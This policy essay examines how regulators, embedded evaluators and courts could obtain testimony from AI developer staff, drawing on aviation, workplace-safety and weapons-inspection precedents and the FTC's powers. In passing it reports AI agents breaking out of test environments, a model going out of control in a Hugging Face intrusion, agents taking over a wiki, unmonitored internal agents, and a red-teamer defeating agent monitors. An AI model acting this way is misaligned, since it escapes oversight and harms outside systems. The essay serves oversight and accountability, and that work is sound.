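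The NTSB also relies on help from the companies involved. An airline or manufacturer can become a "party" to the investigation and contribute technical experts, but it can't send lawyers or insurers as its representatives. By signing the party agreement, it agrees to tell the investigator about any review of its own procedures prompted by the accident and to hand over the findings. The Code of Federal Regulations extends this to privileged findings, which the company must mark so that the NTSB can decide whether the investigation requires publishing them. An AI regulator would gain a lot from a similar agreement, because developers' lawyers can otherwise withhold internal reviews of incidents.

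The law does much less than many people assume to keep what they tell the NTSB from being used against them. Under 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), no one may introduce or use any part of a Board report about an accident in a civil action for damages over a matter mentioned in that report. The ban also covers indirect use. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology*, a federal court struck an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*.

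However, the ban doesn't cover the factual reports that individual investigators write. According to the eCFR's *Definitions*, no statute bars these reports from litigation and the Board doesn't object to their use, though a judge may exclude them under the ordinary rules of evidence. People suing for damages can also question the same witnesses at a deposition. Section 1154(b) applies only to damages suits, so it doesn't stop a prosecutor from using a witness's statements, or an aviation regulator from using them in a case against a pilot's licence. The NTSB may share factual information with other agencies.

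Congress barred the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions in lawsuits, but did not extend that protection to what witnesses tell investigators. The ban keeps the Board from becoming an unpaid expert for one side and gives companies less reason to fight over each sentence of a report. An engineer who asks whether their statements can be used against them should still be told that they can.

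### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024 a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 at about 14,800 feet. The plug is a panel fitted where some versions of the aircraft have an exit. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) concluded that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

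Boeing staff had opened the plug at the company's factory in September 2023 so that a supplier's mechanic could repair some rivets. Company rules required a removal record, which would have led to an inspection after the plug was closed again, but no one created the record. An entry in a work-tracking system for 18 September noted that a mechanic was opening the "door", and a photograph that staff exchanged the next evening showed the plug closed, with bolts missing in all three visible places. These surviving records gave a partial timeline but did not explain how trained people had come to skip the paperwork and leave out the bolts.

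The team lead on duty told investigators that his manager had asked him to open a door and then said it was probably a plug. He said he had replied that he lacked the tools, and that he had never opened a plug. The one mechanic who regularly opened plugs, who had about 25 years' experience, was on leave both days. Four colleagues they interviewed had less than two years' experience with 737 doors, and none had ever opened a plug. They had learned mostly by following other workers around, without a list of tasks to master.

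A quality inspector had given the final approval for covering the area with insulation. She explained that she had checked that others had signed off the rivet work, but had not looked at the aircraft. The records contained her signature, but it took an interview to establish how little she had checked. An AI developer's logs might likewise show that a manager had approved a test, but not whether the manager had read the plan.

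Testimony did not answer every question, because no one admitted to opening or closing the plug, or to knowing who had. The manager of the door team, who was on medical leave, said in a statement that he didn't remember asking for the plug to be opened. In June 2024 a Boeing executive told journalists that the crew that moves aircraft out of the factory had closed it. At the NTSB's hearing that August, after going through the timeline, she agreed that the interviews had not identified who had closed it.

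The NTSB punished Boeing for that media briefing by cutting off its access to investigative information. In *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media*, the agency complained, among other things, that the company had portrayed the inquiry as a search for the individual responsible. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, had already written to two senators that the attention to front-line workers' names might discourage those workers from talking.

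The Board could finish its work without identifying the worker who had left out the bolts, whereas a prosecutor who needed to prove who did it would have had no case. The Board blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight at Boeing, along with poor supervision by the aviation regulator, and made 19 new recommendations.

### Compulsion with protection in Britain

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) prosecutes companies and individuals, so it can't offer witnesses a blame-free inquiry. Section 20 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lets an HSE inspector require anyone who probably has relevant information to answer questions and sign a declaration that the answers are true. The witness may choose one person to be present, and the inspector decides who else may attend. Under subsection 7, however, the answers are not admissible in any proceedings against the witness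 or the witness's spouse or civil partner.

Under the Act, that protection covers answers but not other evidence that an inspector finds by following them up, which American use immunity would also cover. Documents that existed before the inspector asked for them remain usable, and so do the answers in a case against someone else, including the employer. According to HSE's *Witness statements*, a director can't refuse to answer on the ground that the answer would incriminate the company.

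The same guidance tells HSE inspectors to ask for a voluntary statement first where possible, because a court can accept a voluntary statement in writing if the defence agrees, whereas a witness who answered under section 20 will usually have to testify in person. Inspectors should compel an answer only if the witness declines. If an inspector begins to suspect the witness of an offence, the inspector must stop and offer an interview under caution, as the FCA does with criminal suspects.

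HSE's guidance for Scotland, *Collecting witness evidence*, also advises inspectors to consider compulsion if they suspect that a witness may not tell the truth, for instance because of pressure from an employer, because a false statement in a compelled interview is a specific offence. Compulsion may protect the witness too, since prosecutors can use a worker's admission against them if the interview was voluntary but not if it was compelled. A well-advised employee might therefore ask the inspector to compel the interview under section 20.

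### Iraq, 2002 to 2003

In November 2002 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply with its disarmament obligations. UNMOVIC, a UN commission under Hans Blix, handled inspections for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled those for nuclear weapons. The resolution required Iraq to give inspectors "immediate, unimpeded, unrestricted, and private access" to anyone they wanted to interview. The inspectors could choose the place, exclude Iraqi officials, and take interviewees and their families abroad.

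Interviews mattered because Iraq said it had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991 but had few records to prove it. In February 2003 it gave Blix the names of 83 people who had supposedly taken part. If their separate accounts of dates, places and quantities had matched, they might have made up for some of the missing records.

Very few private interviews took place. On 27 January 2003 Blix told the Security Council that UNMOVIC had asked 11 people for interviews in Baghdad, and that all of them had insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on meeting at the government's monitoring office. He suggested that they might want proof that they had said nothing their government disliked. By 7 March UNMOVIC had asked 38 people, and 10 had accepted its terms, seven of them in the previous week. The IAEA had held four interviews without an official in the room by mid-February, but the interviewee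 taped each one. The authorities could demand the tape afterwards, so recording could discourage candour much as an official "minder" would have.

Blix found the interviews useful but doubted that anyone inside Iraq could speak free of pressure. He planned to request interviews abroad but had held none when the inspectors left on 18 March, two days before the American-led invasion. Scientists also had reason to fear going abroad, since they could hardly take every relative along and the government might treat those left behind as a defector's family.

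After the war, American-led investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and in 2004 they concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991. Many of the Iraqis who had denied having such weapons were therefore probably telling the truth. But with a minder present, a scientist who was afraid to tell the truth would have given the same denial as an honest one, so listeners had little reason to believe the denials. More private interviews probably would not have prevented the war, but they would have given truthful witnesses a better chance of being believed.

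An engineer in San Francisco faces a far smaller threat, the loss of a job and perhaps a career. Still, a company lawyer who sits in on interviews and reports back to management affects what people say in a similar way. A developer with nothing to hide has a good reason to let its staff talk to an inspector alone.

### Candour and punishment

A witness deciding whether to tell the truth weighs the consequences of a true answer against those of silence or a lie. The oath makes lying riskier, and a restriction on the use of answers makes honesty safer, but only if it binds whoever the witness fears. Section 20 restrains prosecutors but doesn't protect the witness from an angry employer. OSHA's private interviews offer some protection from the employer, but prosecutors can still use what the witness says. In Iraq neither kind of protection would have been enough, because the witnesses feared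 a government that the inspectors could not control.

Legal protection for employees' answers may also let someone escape deserved punishment, and the damage can spread to other cases, as the two overturned American LIBOR convictions show. The benefit is harder to measure. Boeing's workers spoke quite openly about their poor training, and some told the NTSB that they had been under pressure to work too fast, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing*. They had no legal guarantee about how their answers would be used. Perhaps someone would have admitted to closing the door plug if the law had offered one, or perhaps the people interviewed really didn't know.

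For an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion, an inquiry into causes seems the better choice, with section 20's rule added. The public needs to know quickly why the test environment failed and why warnings had no effect, and the people who can explain this are mostly engineers whose mistakes hardly merit prosecution. Their answers should be inadmissible against them personally but usable against the company. That would give the developer a reason to coach its staff, so investigators should interview them early and separately.

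Routine checks need less formal procedure. An inspector could talk privately to a sample of staff each quarter, without putting them under oath or waiting for a complaint, as OSHA and NRC inspectors can. If these conversations regularly led to fines, staff would soon be as guarded as they would be in a deposition.

When investigators suspect concealment, such as executives hiding an intrusion or destroying logs, they should use the enforcement approach, with sworn testimony, witnesses questioned separately and no general promise of protection. The facts investigators need are the ones the executives have most reason to withhold. Prosecutors can still offer immunity to a junior employee whose evidence they need against someone more senior.

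Often no one will know at the outset which kind of case it is. An investigator who took up Google's late disclosure in September couldn't have known at first whether it came from slow detection or deliberate silence. Existing agencies have rules for what to do when they begin to suspect wrongdoing. HSE inspectors stop the interview, and the NRC has its separate investigations office. The NTSB gives up priority to the FBI if the attorney general, after consulting the Board's chair, finds signs that a crime caused the accident. An AI investigator in the United States would also need to secure the logs and messages before the first protected interview, so that prosecutors could later show that their evidence didn't come from that interview.

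## What AI staff know that documents and model tests do not show

An investigator with every log and message from an AI developer still lacks some of what its staff know. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) complained in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion lacked self-reflection, especially about the company's decisions and safety culture. Companies seldom have a reason to write about such things for outsiders, and sometimes nobody writes them down at all.

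*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts the risks at a developer into three levels: the model itself, the systems around it (such as access controls, monitoring and incident response), and governance, meaning who can approve, stop or override a decision. Evaluators can test a model directly, so interviews probably add least about the model and most about governance.

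### What staff could reveal

On at least eight matters, the people involved are likely to know more than an outsider could learn from documents or from testing a released model:

| Matter | Who would know | Possible records | How to check an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected capabilities seen in training | Researchers who train the model and run early tests | Test results, chat messages from that week | Repeat the test on a saved copy of the model |
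| Capabilities of unreleased models | Evaluation teams, engineers who use the model daily | Internal evaluation reports | Let an outside evaluator test the model |
| Internal deployment | Engineers who run internal tools, managers who approve access | Usage logs, permission lists, approvals | Compare the first use in the logs with the date and limits of the approval |
| Test results left out of reports | Whoever ran the tests or edited the report | Drafts, full results, reviewers' comments | Compare the list of all test runs with the published results |
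| Safety objections overruled | The objector, the decision-maker, others at the meeting | Emails, minutes, launch checklists | Question each person separately, then compare the dates of the objection and the launch |
| Deadline pressure | Testers, project managers | Old and new versions of the schedule | Compare the planned and actual time for testing |
| Security lapses | Security engineers, on-call staff, contractors | Alerts, repair tickets, access logs | Rebuild the sequence from logs and ask the outside victim |
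| Resources promised to safety work | Team leaders, whoever allocates computing power | Budgets, allocation records, refused requests | Compare the promise with monthly allocations |

Researchers at an AI company see what a model can do long before outsiders do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers an unreleased system, Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. An outside evaluator can measure how such a model performs on a chosen task if the developer allows it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But someone who has worked with the model every day for a month can suggest which tasks to choose, perhaps because they saw it do something that nobody had thought to test.

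Staff can also explain how a company runs its models internally. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed several of its own errors. One of them, listed in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, was an instance of unrestricted agents working without monitoring while they had access to sensitive resources. Logs may show when those agents started and what they accessed. The person who started them could say whether they knew the monitoring was off, and whether colleagues often ran agents the same way.

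Some people with relevant knowledge work outside the AI company. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), one outside partner built the tests behind all four break-ins by Anthropic's models, and a misconfiguration left those tests connected to the internet. The partner's engineers may understand that mistake better than anyone at Anthropic. Anthropic found the January break-in, which its first search had missed, while collecting material to share with METR. Outside requests for records can evidently prompt a company to look in places it had overlooked.

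Witnesses may be able to settle simple questions of timing. Earlier reporting said that OpenAI stayed silent for weeks about its agents' takeover of a German-language wiki, but Moody (2026) wrote that the company seemed to have known many months before the news came out. The employees who first noticed the edits could probably give a date, and their messages from that day would confirm or refute it.

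Omissions from a report are harder to find, because nothing in the published text marks them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers tell governments about near misses and about cases where their internal safety procedures failed or nobody adopted them. A developer that left such a case out of its report might still employ the person who cut it from the draft. Most cuts will be innocent, since every report leaves something out, but an investigator who learns of one from that person can ask for the draft and judge.

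Jeremie Harris, whose firm Gladstone AI wrote a report on AI risks for the US State Department, said in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that his talks with researchers made clear how much pressure the labs were under to accelerate. Few managers put such pressure in writing. Its effects are easier to document, such as a testing period cut from four weeks to one, or a launch date left unchanged after a failed test.

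Even promises of resources can be hard to check because of how they are worded. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new safety team, Superalignment, a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had at times struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI's supply was growing fast, so a fifth of the 2023 amount would soon be a much smaller share of the total. An investigator would need the allocation records to learn how much the team received, and would have to ask the team's leaders and the company's executives what each of them thought the promise meant.

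### How private evidence changed METR's view

In October 2026, three METR researchers assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

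The reviewers had read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have thought too highly of the monitoring, even if every sentence in that version was true. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

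This is good evidence that private material can change an outsider's judgement, but weaker evidence for interviews, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked from the internal report alone. The earlier exchange behind METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was closer to an interview, because Anthropic supplied private evidence in conversation as well as in writing. Both the company's report and the review changed as a result.

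METR then got much deeper access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers can't examine most of the evidence for that conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, a reasonable worry about a study of how to do AI research faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe which kinds of evidence were missing, but the public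 still has to rely largely on METR's judgement.

### The 2024 proposal for regular interviews

Two years earlier, the first recommendation in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) was that a US agency, such as the AI Safety Institute or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, hold regular interviews with employees of frontier developers. The paper cited similar interviews in nuclear security and aviation. Monthly interviews with a few researchers at each of the top three to five developers would be a very small programme compared with bank supervision.

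In one of their scenarios, a developer's last model made its research two to three times as fast, and early estimates for the new one suggest a tenfold gain. Evaluators don't believe they could tell if the model were lying to them. Some employees are worried about national security but don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. If an official asked several researchers each month how much faster their work was going, the official would probably hear about the acceleration, even from people who would never have called a hotline.

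Wasil and colleagues also recommended a hotline and auditors stationed at the companies, modeled on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Unlike a hotline, interviews don't depend on an employee's decision to come forward. If an agency talks to many people on a fixed schedule, a manager also can't infer much from a particular engineer's appointment.

Private organisations have adopted more of this idea than the US government has. The Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and the centre's work with developers has mainly been testing models under voluntary agreements. In its autumn study at Anthropic, METR examined much the same question as the scenario, how fast AI is accelerating AI research, but METR is a non-profit with no duty to brief officials every month.

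Some AI staff will talk to academic researchers voluntarily and anonymously. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, held in August and September 2025. The participants included seven research scientists at frontier companies and four who had left one. They discussed whether AI systems would automate AI research, what risks this might bring and which rules could help. A government interviewer would want to know about recent events at their own company. Staff might be more reluctant to discuss those, and anonymity would be much harder to preserve if only a few people knew about them.

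### Embedded assessments

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) is the most detailed plan for placing outside evaluators in AI companies. It argues that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, while many of the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. Evaluators with employee-like access could examine the systems in use, follow up on surprises and help fix weaknesses before they cause an incident. If an incident did happen, they would already know the company's systems. Working on site would also let them see sensitive material under tighter security than remote access allows.

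The paper describes two trials. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, after the Hugging Face intrusion, staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days working at OpenAI. They couldn't query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

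Charnock and colleagues organise their proposal around seven design questions:

| Question | Options | Their recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, security controls and permissions, model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| How should they gather information? | Through infrastructure, staff and documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar work |
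| How long should an assessment last? | A fixed period, a flexible period, or continuously | Continuously |
| When should it take place? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after events, or unannounced | Targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes; periodic reviews only until continuous ones are feasible |
| What terms should apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Settle them in advance; a developer that refuses a request should give reasons |
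| What should the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who should hear about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a similar body, or the government | A senior employee first, then the board, and the government if other mechanisms fail |

Access to staff includes interviews, questionnaires, demonstrations, meetings and messaging channels. Evaluators with this access could ask an engineer a quick question and check the answer against the system the same day, which a government lawyer who needs a subpoena for each witness can't do.

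The paper also covers the drawbacks. Evaluators may accidentally see trade secrets, and hosting them takes up employees' time. Developers may also fear that evaluators will uncover improprieties that harm the company's reputation or expose it to legal action. The proposed remedies include vetting, supervision, and contracts with a cooling-off period before an evaluator can take certain other jobs.

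In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to ongoing, employee-like access for outside evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then committed to such access too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signalled general support without committing to anything specific.

Anthropic has gone furthest in carrying it out. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. Anthropic reasoned that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety but could show it to evaluators, who would then publish their evidence and conclusions. It named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team has six people,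 with company equipment and desks in the office, and Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

### Invited evaluators and legal powers

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. By the standards for an accountant auditing a company's books, METR might have to recuse itself.

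The objection about authority is hard to answer because an invited evaluator loses access if the company ends the agreement, and a company is most likely to want to end it when it has something serious to hide. An arrangement based on office access also leaves out former employees, who often have less to fear from the company and can be subpoenaed.

But the essay's conclusion that METR provides no meaningful check seems too strong. METR found vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about, its request for transcripts led to the discovery of a break-in, and it has publicly disagreed with the company on important points. A subpoena might have produced none of these results, because a lawyer has to know roughly what to ask for. Embedded evaluators can spend weeks learning how a company works, and staff who see them every day may mention problems they would never raise in front of an investigator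 and a court reporter.

The two kinds of access can also interfere with each other. If a government agency later subpoenaed an evaluator's notes, staff's casual remarks over lunch could become evidence. Charnock and colleagues suggest clear procedures for handling legally compelled disclosure, but a contract between a company and an evaluator can't override a valid subpoena. A developer that expected an investigation might therefore restrict what evaluators saw. The law could partly solve this by requiring embedded assessments and by protecting staff from having what they tell evaluators used against them personally, as section 20 does for British safety interviews.

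### Sworn testimony in *Musk v. OpenAI*

The best test so far of what sworn questioning can reveal about a frontier developer is a private lawsuit. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024, alleging that its leaders had abandoned its charitable mission for profit. The lawyers deposed people who had said little in public about the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and reinstated him within five days.

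OpenAI had already paid for an inquiry into those events. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, but in March 2024 OpenAI published only a short summary. According to that summary, the board had lost trust in Altman, and its decision to remove him was not due to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist when the board fired Altman, gave a deposition on 1 October 2025. He had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and that most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He had not checked some of its claims with the people they concerned. Someone who read only the memo could have taken it for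 a senior insider's first-hand account, but the follow-up questions revealed how much of it was second-hand.

Sutskever also revealed that in the days after the firing the board had discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. This was important and new to the public, but he didn't know which company had approached the other.

Murati had more direct knowledge of at least one safety matter. In a deposition played at the 2026 trial, she testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board, an internal committee that reviews models before release. She asked Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, who gave her a different account, and she concluded that Altman's statement was untrue. A journalist had published a version of this story in 2025, but the deposition added sworn testimony from a named witness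 who had heard the remark herself. Her testimony could not establish whether Altman had lied or misunderstood his lawyers, and he defended his honesty when he testified.

Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that Altman had not told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT, and that they had stopped trusting the information he gave them. Toner had made most of these points on a podcast in 2024. Rosie Campbell, a former employee who had worked on preparing for more powerful AI, said Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board had evaluated it. The press had already reported this in 2024. Campbell did not think the release itself was very dangerous, but she worried about the precedent.

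Some of the most striking evidence in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came from a private journal that Greg Brockman, the company's president, kept in 2017. In it he wondered how he might make a billion dollars and whether it would be wrong to convert the charity without Musk. No interviewer would have got such candid answers from him eight years later, though on the witness stand he could give his own account of what he had meant. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, so the court never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

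Very little of the testimony concerned technical risk. The judge had told the lawyers that the dangers of AI were not on trial, and the lawyers asked mostly about money, promises and whether people had been honest with each other. When witnesses discussed safety, they mainly talked about skipped reviews and the closure of safety teams. The public learned almost nothing about surprising results in training, unreleased models or security.

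The choice of questions explains this better than any reluctance to answer. Sutskever and Murati were among the people best able to describe what OpenAI's unreleased models could do in 2023, but Musk's lawyers had little reason to ask about that. A safety regulator would have asked different questions and, if it had acted promptly, could have asked them while the witnesses' memories were fresher. Sutskever testified almost two years after Altman's firing, by which time the models he had worked on were obsolete.

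### Where staff knowledge runs out

An engineer can testify reliably about what a model did and what the team concluded, but nobody may know why the model did it. Anthropic's researchers knew Claude far better than any regulator did, yet they withdrew much of their first explanation of its break-ins six weeks after giving it. An investigator should treat a witness's explanation of a model's behaviour as a hypothesis and test it on the model where possible.

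People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, sixteen experienced programmers estimated that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks had taken 19% longer with the tools. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at estimating their own speed. This is a problem for interviews about how much AI is speeding up AI research, because an engineer's impression may be the first evidence available.

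Anthropic had a similar problem when it used a staff survey as evidence in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) concluded that the results were weak evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Unlike a survey, an interview allows the interviewer to ask what a respondent meant, but ten interviews are still a small sample.

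Most employees know only their own project, and developers restrict access to their most valuable research, so even a senior researcher may not know what another team's model can do. An investigator who questioned only the leaders who handled OpenAI's July alarm could have received honest answers and still missed what another team saw in May.

Well-informed people may also disagree honestly. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Two researchers could therefore testify truthfully about the same results and still disagree about whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. If a regulator treated every such disagreement as a sign of concealment, staff would soon start agreeing on their answers beforehand.

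## Who in the United States can compel AI staff to testify

No American agency has the specific job of questioning AI researchers about the safety of their work. An official who wants sworn answers has to use a power that lawmakers created for another purpose, such as protecting consumers or investors, and keep the questions roughly within it. The FTC has gone furthest in using such a power so far. Congressional committees can ask about almost anything they might legislate on, but they may struggle to punish a witness who refuses to answer. State attorneys general have powers much like the FTC's, and California's attorney general may have the best legal basis for asking about catastrophic risk.

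### The FTC investigation up to December 2026

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Technology executives had signed the self-regulatory accord at the White House only the day before (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says the investigation began in the summer. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported that it began before an unreleased OpenAI model went out of control, presumably in the Hugging Face intrusion of July. If so, the intrusion can't have prompted the investigation, though such incidents have since become a large part of it.

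As part of the investigation, the FTC also planned to request information from METR, a non-profit evaluator, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by two broadcasters. METR is probably a source of evidence rather than a suspect, because the FTC's power to punish unfair or deceptive conduct mostly doesn't extend to charities. But the FTC can demand information from any person or organisation, including evaluators who have spent weeks inside a developer.

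The FTC then sent the document demands on 14 October. Each was about 50 pages long, compared with about 20 for its 2023 demand to OpenAI, which concerned false statements by ChatGPT and data security. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency would send further demands to third-party AI organisations and planned to compel top executives to testify about their products.

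The demands for testimony went out on 26 October. A spokesperson gave Curi no details about the recipients outside Anthropic. At that point, OpenAI was the only other AI company that had received a document demand.

No one was publicly known to have testified by early December, but this is weak evidence that no one had, because the FTC questions witnesses in private and rarely comments on it. The two rounds of demands were only twelve days apart, which left very little time for a company to search its records and for investigators to read them. If the first hearings took place soon afterwards, the questioners may have known little more about the incidents than the companies had published.

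### From the demand to the hearing

Section 20 of the Federal Trade Commission Act sets out how the agency compels evidence about unfair or deceptive practices. The commissioners first pass a resolution that authorises compulsory demands for evidence on a given topic. In November 2023 they passed a ten-year resolution for AI products and services, so staff may not need a new vote for each AI company, whereas SEC staff now need a vote for each investigation. A commissioner must still sign every civil investigative demand (CID).

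A CID can require any combination of documents, written answers and testimony. It must state the conduct under investigation and the law that conduct may have broken. A CID for testimony can name a person or the company. A company must choose one or more representatives to testify on the topics listed in the CID, and they must prepare by finding out what the company knows. Testimony from the company suits questions about policy, such as who could approve internet access for a test. To learn what a particular engineer saw in May, an investigator should name the engineer, because a company representative will have learned the answer from colleagues and lawyers.

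The recipient's lawyers must meet FTC staff within 14 days to discuss any objections. Most disputes end at this stage, often with a narrower demand or a later deadline. A recipient who still objects can petition the commissioners to limit or quash the demand, normally within 20 days of receiving it, and the commissioners have 40 days to decide under the agency's rules. The petition becomes public, which is a deterrent for a company in the middle of selling shares because it would have to describe the demand in order to challenge it.

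The witness may bring a lawyer to the investigational hearing, but the two can't confer while a question is pending except to discuss a privilege. The statute keeps other people out, so a manager can't sit in, but it doesn't stop the company from paying for the witness's lawyer or using the same lawyer itself. Afterwards the witness may read the transcript and correct it, giving reasons for each change, though the original answer stays in the record.

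If someone ignores a civil investigative demand (CID), the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce it, so a determined witness can delay testifying by several months, much as Musk did with the SEC.

The FTC must keep the transcripts confidential, but it may share them with other federal agencies and state law enforcers that promise to protect them. It can't cite confidentiality to withhold them from Congress. Prosecutors, a state attorney general or a hostile congressional committee may therefore eventually read what an engineer said in a consumer case.

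Section 6(b) of the same Act gives the FTC a separate power to order companies to file written reports, which it can require under oath, even when it suspects no violation. In January 2024 it sent such orders to OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft about their investments and partnerships, and in September 2025 to seven companies about companion chatbots. A regulator can use these orders to compare an entire industry on the same questions. It could, for example, ask every frontier developer how many of its agents run without monitoring. But the reports share the weaknesses of other written answers, and the FTC took a year to publish its study of the partnerships.

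### Safety claims and dangerous research

Deceptive and unfair conduct have separate legal tests, and deception is usually much easier to prove.

A practice is deceptive if a company says or omits something that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about a matter that affects their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to mislead. If a developer told its customers that it monitored all of its agents, an engineer could supply most of the FTC's case, without accusing anyone of lying, by testifying that monitoring was off for some agents in March and that colleagues knew.

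A practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The FTC has used this test against companies with careless security. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), an appeals court let it sue a hotel group after hackers stole card details from hundreds of thousands of guests. If an AI agent broke into another company's system and exposed people's data, those people could make a similar complaint. The test is much harder to apply to a research team that trains a model capable of designing dangerous viruses and keeps it on its own servers. No consumer has bought the model, no one has yet been injured, and the FTC would have to persuade a judge that an injury was likely.

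However, frontier developers publish a great deal about safety, and an investigator can ask about nearly anything that bears on whether their statements are true. If a company has written that an unreleased model posed a low risk, its staff's doubts about that model become relevant to a deception inquiry, provided that customers or users might have relied on the statement. This lets the FTC ask about internal research, but a developer that publishes long risk reports faces many more questions than one that publishes nothing. A lawyer could reasonably advise a developer that publishes such reports to publish less.

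A settlement might be the most lasting result. FTC settlement orders usually run for 20 years, often require regular outside assessments in security cases, and carry civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. They also commonly require the company to let FTC staff interview any employee who agrees. Such an order against a frontier developer would create something close to routine supervision, though employees could still decline to talk until the agency issued a new demand.

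### When courts stop an agency

Judges rarely refuse to enforce an agency's demand. The usual test comes from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), in which the FTC had ordered salt producers to report on their compliance with an earlier ruling against price-fixing. The Supreme Court compared the agency's power to that of a grand jury, which can investigate on mere suspicion or to make sure that no one is breaking the law, and said that even "official curiosity" would have been enough reason for the order. Under the test, a demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is definite enough, and the information is reasonably relevant.

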